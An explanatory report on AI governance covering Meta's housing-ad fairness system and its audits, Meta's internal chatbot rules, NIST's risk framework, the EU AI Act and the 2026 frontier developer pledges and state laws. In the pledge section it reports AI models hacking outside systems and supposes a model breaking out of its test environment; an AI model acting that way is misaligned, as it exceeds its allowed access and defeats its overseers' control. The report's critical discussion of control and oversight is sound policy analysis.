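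In a two-week test by the system's designers at Meta, the share of housing ads with a gap above 10% fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race, as Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*.

### Measuring fairness by guessing people's race

Meta could not have measured the racial gap without guessing users' race. A company that promises both privacy and fairness, as Meta did in its pillars, has to decide how much guessing to allow. IBM faced a similar choice when it gathered strangers' Flickr photographs to make its facial analysis more accurate.

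VRS limits the intrusion by keeping no estimate of race in Meta's user database, working with group totals, and withholding each user's race and sex from the bidding model. Engineers also left out of the activity summary any data that directly contained or came from those attributes. But the model can help an under-served group only if people's activity gives some indication of who belongs to that group, so VRS still relies on patterns that go with race.

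The estimates also contain errors. A Black user who has a surname common among white people and lives in a mostly white area will probably count as white. Such errors would be a serious problem if a bank used the method to decide on one person's loan. They matter less in a total over thousands of impressions, but they can still distort it if they affect mainly one group. Meta also leaves out some impressions, for example when it does not know a user's area or too few people live there for a reliable estimate.

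### The targets and the reviewer's checks

On 6 January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the percentage of housing ads that had to have a gap of at most 10% and the percentage that had to have a gap of at most 5%. The strictest targets took effect at the end of that year. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Meta had proposed Guidehouse and paid for its work, with the department's consent. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results for the first eight months of 2024.

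| Measure | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, gap of 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, gap of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race, gap of 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta also met four slightly lower targets that applied when the count included every ad with at least 300 impressions. The landlord's ad in the example, with a gap of 14%, would have exceeded both limits. Up to 19% of the larger ads could have a racial gap above 10% without putting Meta in breach.

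Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for the first of these periods identified two faults. A software problem had made some samples of the eligible audience too small, and Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category. Guidehouse calculated that neither fault was large enough to change the verdict. It also found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for estimating race, but considered that threshold reasonable because others in the field use it.

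Guidehouse tested Meta's calculations on artificial data, but for real ads it had only the totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse reported a difference of exactly zero between its figures and Meta's for the second period. This confirms that Meta did the sums correctly, but it is weaker evidence about who saw the ads.

### A test that did not depend on Meta's data

Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Southern California tested VRS by buying their own ads, an experiment described in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). They built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. The ads were for things other than housing, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, because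 Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label.

VRS did what the settlement required. The racial gap was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the results of the VRS ads themselves, which probably made the system look somewhat more effective than it was, but the change was large and consistent.

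With VRS on, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, so VRS narrowed the gap without benefiting the under-served group. When the researchers instead split the budget equally among four groups defined by race and sex, they usually reached more people in every group than VRS did. The loss of reach therefore resulted from Meta's design and could have been avoided without giving up fairness.

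Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the targets. Meta has to balance impressions, not people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as having no gap between the sexes. Small and large ads count equally, so Meta could in principle meet its racial target while exempting the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. The researchers did not show that Meta had exempted large ads.

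Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend VRS voluntarily to ads for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not cover. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, about 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% they got with VRS off. This was a single ad, run on three audiences, and Meta had never promised the same limits for jobs and credit. Still, Meta used the same framework in all three areas, and it worked well only for housing, where the company had a legal target to meet.

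### The team dissolved in November 2023

On 18 November 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was breaking up the Responsible AI team. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its core products, and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. In 2022 Meta had already disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had run workshops to help product teams foresee harm.

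Meta's reason has some merit. VRS succeeded because engineers built it into the advertising auction, which a separate ethics team could not have done through advice alone. But a central team can compare products with one another, and its members may well find it easier to object to a launch than staff in a product group would, because they do not report to the manager whose launch they might delay.

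Dissolving the team had no visible effect on housing ads. Guidehouse found that Meta met its targets for September to December 2023, when the team was dissolved, and the 2024 results for race exceeded the targets by at least the margin the law required. Meta still had to report to the government every four months, whoever worked on VRS. The settlement did not protect the team's other projects, such as Fairness Flow and the impact assessment, so Meta could drop or shrink them without telling anyone.

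The court's supervision also had an end date, 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The settlement required Meta to run VRS only until then, although the law against housing discrimination still applies.

### What chatbots could say to children

The settlement dealt with one kind of harm in one product, housing ads. It did not apply to the chatbots that Meta added to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp starting in 2023.

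On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out rules for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to produce false information if it was labelled false, and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

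According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta therefore had written standards and a formal review, much as a responsible AI framework requires, but the reviewers approved conduct that few parents would accept. Nobody can know whether the old Responsible AI team would have objected.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were wrong and contradicted Meta's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Two weeks later, after a US senator opened an investigation, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have romantic conversations with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers'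 access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

### Meta's frameworks of 2025 and 2026

Meta's newer documents deal mainly with catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta assesses how much a model would help someone carry out any of the attacks on a list. It will not release a model that would help significantly. It will stop developing a model if the model would enable an otherwise impossible attack and Meta can't reduce the risk. In April 2026, Meta released its Muse Spark model under a revised version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and also tested the model for loss of human control.

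These commitments are more specific than the pillars of 2021 because they name outcomes that would stop a release. But Meta itself judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the 2025 framework would not have applied to the chatbot rules, because it covers risks such as help with building weapons, not chatbots flirting with children. Meanwhile, Meta was moving towards less human review of ordinary products. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks. Meta said people would still handle new and complex cases.

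Meta's firmest obligations on children's safety, like those on housing, came from a lawsuit. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The proposed terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can change, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. (Shahid, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, 2026). Independent auditors will check compliance for five years. The privacy group EPIC objected that much of the settlement only obliges Meta to provide protections it already claimed to offer.

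## NIST: a company vocabulary made into a public standard

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had tested 189 facial recognition algorithms in 2019, published the US government's main guide to managing AI risk. Any organisation can use the guide, but it contains no figures, unlike the housing settlement, which set exact figures that bound only Meta.

### How NIST wrote the framework

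NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 to maintain the country's standards of measurement, and its work now ranges from atomic clocks to cybersecurity. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or take a product off the market.

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST started with a public request for information and a concept paper, and held three workshops with companies, academics and civil society groups. It issued drafts on 17 March and 18 August 2022, according to Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, and took comments on both. NIST published the final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), on 26 January 2023. According to its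 *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency posts the comments it received, so outsiders can check who asked for what, which they could not do when Microsoft and Google drafted their principles.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST mostly writes of "trustworthy" AI, and it lists seven characteristics.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the framework | Source NIST credits or refers to |
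|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps working under stated conditions | International standards on quality management and trustworthiness |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | International standard on trustworthiness |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users, and it withstands unexpected events or fails gracefully | The same standard; NIST's cybersecurity guides |
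| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs | None |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its outputs mean | NIST's own research |
| Privacy-enhanced | Its design protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data | NIST's privacy framework |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers deal with harmful bias and discrimination | NIST's own report on bias |

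NIST separates three ideas that many company lists treat as one. Transparency means telling people what happened, explainability means telling them how the system reached a decision, and interpretability means telling them why it did so and what the result means for them. Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant. The employer can tell her what happened by saying that software scored her CV. It can tell her how the decision was made by saying that the software compares CVs with those of past staff, and why by saying that she scored badly for lack of experience.

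On fairness, NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias: systemic bias, which comes from institutions and society; statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples; and the cognitive biases of the people who build a system or read its outputs. All three can occur without prejudice. NIST also warns that a system can give balanced results across groups and still be unfair, for instance if disabled people cannot use it.

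In NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics, "valid and reliable" is the base that supports the others, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. For example, a hiring tool that scored applicants at random would select men and women at about the same rate, need no personal data and be very easy to explain, but it would turn away good applicants for no reason. Validity is not enough by itself, and NIST also calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable. Unlike NIST, most companies leave accuracy off their lists.

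In NIST's diagram, "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the other characteristics, because NIST considers it related to all of them. A customer can't check a supplier's claim that its tool is fair and secure if the supplier won't release any test results. NIST writes that accountability "presupposes transparency" but never defines accountability, which is odd in a document meant to provide a common language.

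### Four functions, applied to a hiring tool

The second half of the framework describes four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which are outcomes an organisation should be able to document. NIST mentions a "hiring profile" as one way to adapt the framework to a particular use, but provides no template.

Suppose a hotel chain buys software that scores CVs for reception jobs from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview everyone who scores above 60.

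*Govern* is about the organisation. The chain records that its head of recruitment runs the tool and that a named executive answers for the decision to use it. It lists the tool in its inventory of AI systems, notes which laws apply, including those against employment discrimination, and plans training for recruiters. Because an outside firm supplies the software, the chain also sets out what recruiters will do if the software fails.

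*Map* covers the setting in which the chain will use the tool. The chain writes that the tool is for reception jobs and not for promotions or dismissals. It lists the people the tool could harm and estimates how likely and how serious each harm is. For example, it might note that the supplier trained the model on the CVs of past staff, so the model will probably score people too low if they took years off to raise children. The chain also records the benefit it expects, such as recruiters' hours saved, and how much risk it will accept. It then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead.

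*Measure* is about testing. The chain runs the tool on 2,000 old applications, half of them from women. In the results, 300 men and 210 women score above 60.

ratio of selection rates = (210 / 1,000) / (300 / 1,000) = 0.70

It records this ratio, the test set and the method. To check validity, it compares the scores of the people it hired with their managers' later ratings. It can't do the same for people it rejected, because it never saw them work. NIST expects organisations to document what they cannot measure, so the employer records this gap too. Experts who did not develop the tool should take part in regular assessments.

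*Manage* covers what to do with the results. NIST says an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a serious risk. The chain could ask the supplier to remove employment gaps from the model's inputs and then test again. It could drop the tool and use a standard application form, since NIST asks organisations to consider non-AI alternatives. Or it could accept the ratio of 0.70 and record its reasons. If it keeps the tool, it documents the remaining risks, names someone who can switch the tool off, gives applicants a way to appeal and sets a date for the next test.

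### No thresholds, certificate or penalty

NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the chain would not learn from it whether 0.70 is acceptable. NIST does tell organisations to follow existing rules, such as the rule of thumb US employment agencies published in 1978, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Where no such rules exist, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. A company in an unregulated field could choose a very lax limit, document it carefully and still have used the framework as NIST intended.

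NIST had a good reason to leave out numerical limits. It wrote for every sector and every use of AI, and a limit that suits recruitment software would be meaningless for a driverless train. The framework is also optional. Organisations may apply some subcategories and ignore others. NIST doesn't certify those that apply all 72, and there is no penalty for applying none. In the strictest passage, NIST writes that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, but each organisation judges for itself whether a risk is unacceptable.

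NIST acknowledged that using the framework would not by itself give organisations the right incentives. It left the question of whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy to later evaluations.

### From voluntary text to legal duty

In May 2019, before NIST began its work, 42 countries adopted the OECD's AI principles, which Meta later drew on. Under the five principles, AI should contribute to inclusive growth and people's well-being, respect human values and treat people fairly, be transparent and explainable, and work robustly, securely and safely, and the organisations and people behind it should be accountable for it. They are not legally binding, but other bodies have reused the OECD's wording. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's, and the definition in the European Union's AI Act closely follows a later OECD version.

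A second route is certification. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, according to a timeline Schlenoff presented at an American National Standards Institute summit. An organisation that adopts the standard must set an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. Much of this resembles the NIST framework, but an outside auditor can certify compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer can require the certificate in a contract. A 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so the one Google holds does not show that Gemini is accurate or fair.

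Lawmakers can also attach legal consequences to the NIST text itself. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a defence against some claims if they found the violation through their own review and substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

The EU's AI Act treats AI used for certain purposes, such as recruitment and loan decisions, as high-risk. Several of its legal requirements for these systems match NIST's characteristics.

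- *Transparency* (Article 13): employers and other users must be able to interpret the outputs, and the supplier must give them instructions that explain the system's capabilities, limits and accuracy.
- *Human oversight* (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its outputs and stop it.
- *Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity* (Article 15): the system must reach an "appropriate" level of each throughout its life, and it must withstand attacks such as tampering with its training data.

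A supplier that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the EU, the hotel chain would also have duties, including assigning trained people to oversee the tool and telling applicants that it uses the tool.

The word "appropriate" leaves almost as much open as NIST did. EU lawmakers meant technical standards to fill in the detail, and the law presumes that a company following the official standards complies. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, it gave the missing standards as one reason.

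| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, when the underlying problem was that they demanded too much. Companies would have struggled to prove "appropriate" accuracy in August 2026 without standards to measure it against. But the delay leaves job and loan applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

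### The instruction to revise the framework

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025, instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The administration argued that AI should respect free speech and that the systems the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

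NIST has little to delete from the 2023 text. It mentions neither misinformation nor climate change by name, although it recommends that organisations assess the environmental impact of their models. A 2024 supplement on generative AI does discuss misinformation. One category under "govern" covers diversity, and recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility and draw on diverse teams. Without that category, the framework would still recommend that the hotel chain test its tool for bias. But the chain would have less encouragement to consult people who had taken career breaks, who might be the first to suspect a problem with employment gaps. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) advised that companies relying on the framework might have to supplement it if they still wanted to protect against these risks.

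How the change came about matters more than the deletions, because NIST had spent about 18 months consulting the public on a text it wanted to be "consensus-driven", and the White House then instructed it to change part of that text. Google's management had changed the company's principles on its own authority five months earlier, and the government document was no harder to change. In August 2026, NIST's website still carried the 2023 text, and the page for its *Executive Summary* (2023) had a notice that a revised version was in progress.

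NIST's newer publications are mainly about testing and security. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models. In April the agency proposed a version of the framework for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) justify it in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* on the grounds that AI in such high-stakes settings needs to be trustworthy. In July NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If the data stay private, developers will find it harder to train a model on the answers. In August NIST released a draft on evaluating AI across different uses, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and in November a draft classification of attacks on AI agents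 (NIST, 2026). This work addresses a weakness NIST acknowledged in 2023, that experts did not agree on how to measure trustworthiness.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". NIST now describes its mission as strengthening trust in "super intelligence (SI)", even where it means the systems it used to call AI.

### Where the terms came from

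Companies can claim the phrase "responsible AI" as their own, though NIST also uses it and explains the idea with ISO documents on social responsibility and ethics. Companies also published most of NIST's other terms before NIST did, and many of them are in Microsoft's six principles of 2018.

That overlap does not show that NIST took the terms from Microsoft. In the framework, NIST credits no company for any of the definitions. Congress had told NIST in the 2020 Act which aspects of trustworthiness to define, including explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, validation and interpretability. Many of the ideas are older. A US government committee drew up principles of fair information practice in 1973. The computer scientists' workshops on fairness and transparency came before any company's list, and the US Defense Department was funding research on explainable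 AI by 2017. "Validity", the base of NIST's diagram, comes from quality management, and psychologists have long used the idea in testing job applicants.

Industry may still have had a good deal of influence that the credits don't show. Company employees sit on the ISO committees whose definitions NIST borrowed, and some belonged to the expert group that prepared the OECD principles. Companies also comment on NIST's drafts. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), for example, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, drew on its member firms' expertise to argue for separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose systems. NIST calls itself a "neutral convener" of groups that disagree but promises on the same page to be "an active voice for industry" in setting standards, and a trade union or civil rights group could fairly ask how it can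 be both.

Most of the framework's terms came from sources other than companies, but its design is close to what companies had requested. The trade body ITI had asked for voluntary standards and no one-size-fits-all rules, and NIST set out to write a framework that was voluntary and "pro-innovation", without "one-size-fits-all requirements". This similarity doesn't prove that lobbying shaped the design, because Congress had ordered a voluntary framework and NIST had used the same design for its cybersecurity guide in 2014.

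## The joint pledges of frontier AI developers in 2026

NIST wrote its framework for any organisation that builds or buys AI. Two joint statements in late 2026 involved a much smaller group, the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House agreement on internal controls and audits. On 4 December, a British foundation published ten principles that it had drafted with several of the same companies. Both documents are voluntary and concentrate on keeping powerful AI under human control. They contain little about privacy or fairness between groups, which Microsoft and Google had both included in their 2018 principles.

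### The White House agreement

President Trump published the agreement as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The agreement is also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

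The companies signed after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the best-known incident, a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

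The agreement fits on one page and sets out four layers of control.

- *Internal controls*: the company monitors what each model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
- *An internal safety team*: the people who oversee the models have enough authority to make the controls work.
- *Outside evaluation*: independent evaluators assess the company's work.
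- *A board committee*: an independent committee of the board reviews reports on how the controls are working.

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment a week before its planned release. The controls should detect this, and the safety team should be able to halt the tests. Outside evaluators should check whether it could happen again. The board committee should hear about it even if the release managers would rather not report it. Duball reports that the requirements for outside evaluation are broad. Their effect therefore depends largely on what the evaluators get to see and whether a bad result would delay a release.

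Some signatories already do part of this. Google, for example, lets the UK AI Security Institute test its models. But its AGI Futures Council, which advises on long-term risks, consists of senior managers and directors of Alphabet. If "independent" excludes people who run the company, Google would probably need a different body to meet the fourth commitment.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The White House announced no means of enforcement, so a company that breaks its promise may be embarrassed but faces no penalty under the agreement. Trump did say that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that this list omits the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and a false public promise can count as deception.

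The signatories and parts of the administration disagree about how much the agreement settles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a complete achievement, in Basu's account. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Washington was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

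In early December, the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the news site Semafor.

| Deadline | What each company must have in place |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal safety team and partnerships with outside evaluators |
| 31 January 2027 | Internal controls and an independent committee to review compliance |

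LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Both deadlines are for setting things up, so a company could meet the first by appointing a team and signing a contract with an evaluator, before anyone had tested a model. It would also have its evaluators a month before the deadline for the controls they would presumably assess.

### The Dumfries House Principles

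On 17 September 2026, King Charles III brought AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. People from government and civil society also attended, according to *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then developed a text in confidential talks with the participants. It published the text on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

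The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell which company objected to what. Cathy O'Neil made the same complaint in 2016 about the industry's private meetings.

There are ten principles. The right-hand column gives the nearest match among the seven that recur in older sets.

| Dumfries House principle | Nearest older principle |
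|---|---|
| AI is an essential engine of human progress | None |
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | Safety |
| AI must serve people and the environment | None |
| Power brings responsibility and should not go unaccountable | Accountability |
| Human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate" | Accountability |
| The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital | None |
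| AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" | Safety, and partly accuracy and interpretability |
| People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly | Fairness, in a different sense |
| AI can and should create more fulfilling work, which adds to human dignity | None |
| AI can and should bring more of the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people | None |

Several of these principles are beliefs about AI, so a company cannot break them. The principles come with more specific "practical implications", according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. Under these, when AI plays a part in a decision with very serious consequences, for example in health, justice, education or security, the person affected should be able to appeal to a human. Children and vulnerable adults need particular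 protection from manipulation. Data centres that damage the environment, or that companies build without consulting local people, may not be sustainable.

An outsider could check whether a hospital or a court lets people appeal to a human. Thesis9 does not include lending in its list of areas, so a bank could argue that a refused loan is not consequential enough to qualify. Google made a similar promise in 2018 and dropped it in 2025.

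The fifth principle is also narrower than some press accounts suggest. Its headline requires human accountability, whereas ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that humans must always be in control of the technology. A general can be accountable for an autonomous weapon's strike, and be court-martialed for it, without having been able to stop the weapon.

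In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation says it wants the principles to express human values and limits against which people can judge their choices. It says the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system" and cannot resolve every philosophical and ethical question, such as what form AI will ultimately take, or how people will see themselves once they are no longer the only source of advanced intelligence.

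### Whether the companies signed

Reports differ on how far the companies committed themselves to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in Ghana's The New Statesman, says they agreed to the principles. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News says their representatives were "on hand" at the launch.

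The foundation's own announcement supports the weaker reading, since it lists no signatories. It describes the guests at the palace as people who had contributed to the principles, including "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies. The clearest endorsement comes from George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments and said that "we welcome" the principles. Unless the foundation publishes signatures, the companies are best described as participants in the drafting.

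Critics can accuse the six companies at the White House of breaking their word, because each signed a document. If critics made a similar accusation about the Dumfries House Principles, Amazon could reply that some of its staff had joined a discussion. Thesis9 still sees some value in the principles, because campaigners and journalists can quote them at any company that publicly welcomed them.

### What moved to the front and what dropped out

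Most principles in the older sets were about how a system affects the people it is used on, such as a bank's loan applicants, while the White House agreement is about whether the developer can control its own model. Safety, security and accountability are the closest of the seven principles to the agreement, but even these have changed. Security, for example, used to mean protecting a system from attackers, and the signatories now also have to protect other people's systems from their models.

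The four layers don't include fairness between groups. The Dumfries House Principles use the word "fairly", but they apply it to how society shares AI's benefits and burdens. A speech recognition company could donate generously to schools in poor areas, in keeping with that principle, and still sell a product that makes nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. Privacy appears in neither the four layers nor the ten headline principles. Accuracy, always the least popular of the seven, is covered only by the word "honest", though an honest model can still be wrong.

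The pledges go further than the early principle sets on human control and audits. Microsoft likewise emphasized human control in September, listing it first in its draft code for models. The early principle sets rarely included outside evaluation. Buolamwini and Gebru tested companies' facial analysis software uninvited, whereas the White House signatories have promised to bring evaluators in.

### The safety frameworks behind the shift

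The new emphasis began with documents that the developers wrote for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks, and Meta published its own in February 2025.

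These frameworks tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A developer chooses a capability that worries it and sets a threshold, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then tests each new model against the threshold. Testers might ask one group of volunteers to plan the work with the model and another to plan it with only a search engine, then have experts grade the plans. If the model makes a large difference, the developer must add safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards are not good enough, it should not release the model.

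In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold in the company's policy for help with such weapons.

Fairness fits badly into this scheme. A model usually has to be quite capable before it can help someone make a weapon, so a developer can reasonably wait until it reaches a threshold before acting on that risk. But a model can discriminate without being very capable. The facial analysis products of 2017 had very limited abilities and still made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. A more capable model may discriminate less, or in ways that are harder to notice. A company that organises its safety work around dangerous capabilities will therefore tend to leave fairness and privacy to other teams and documents. Microsoft, for example, has both a Responsible AI Standard and a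 separate framework for its most advanced models.

### Severe risks and present harms

Supporters of the new emphasis argue that the worst dangers have become real. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a policy paper from December, cites "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and AI's discovery of critical software flaws as evidence that "once-hypothetical risks are now concrete". Demis Hassabis, now chairman of Google DeepMind, said at the palace that the time left to get the science right was shrinking, and that safety and security research needed an order of magnitude more resources. The scale and permanence of the harm also matter, since an epidemic can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse its decision to refuse a loan.

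There is also a legal argument for the change, which is that pledges are more useful where the law has a gap. Older US laws already forbid discrimination in lending and housing, as Meta's settlement showed, but no US law written for the most severe risks of frontier models was in force until California's took effect in January 2026.

Critics argue that this emphasis draws attention away from the people AI harms now. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives this view a theoretical basis. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but were nothing like "a separate species", and rejects the view of AI as a potential superintelligence. If they are right, much of the effort that now goes into preventing a loss of control should go to familiar problems such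 as discrimination and surveillance.

The hacking incidents of 2026 are evidence that controlling AI is already a problem. They are weaker evidence for the gravest predictions, because a poorly contained model can break into a server without being close to superintelligent. Harm to individuals is also well documented, from wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches to Meta's rules on what chatbots could say to children.

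Nobody has shown that the joint pledges caused companies to spend less on fairness or privacy, and a company can work on both kinds of harm. But a pledge signed at the White House gets more attention from boards and reporters than an internal standard does. The four layers contain no commitment that someone whose voice a product keeps mishearing could hold the company to. The Dumfries House text does cover a present harm, the manipulation of children.

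### Three state laws

While Congress has been deadlocked and Trump has opposed federal legislation, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same severe risks. All three laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the New York and California laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits.

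| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of critical incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California's law also protects whistleblowers. These protections could help in a case like OpenAI's, where employees reportedly gave warnings that managers did not act on.

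The laws have much in common with the pledges. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm from a biased loan model would fall far short of that threshold. The state also leaves each developer to write its own framework, much as NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk.

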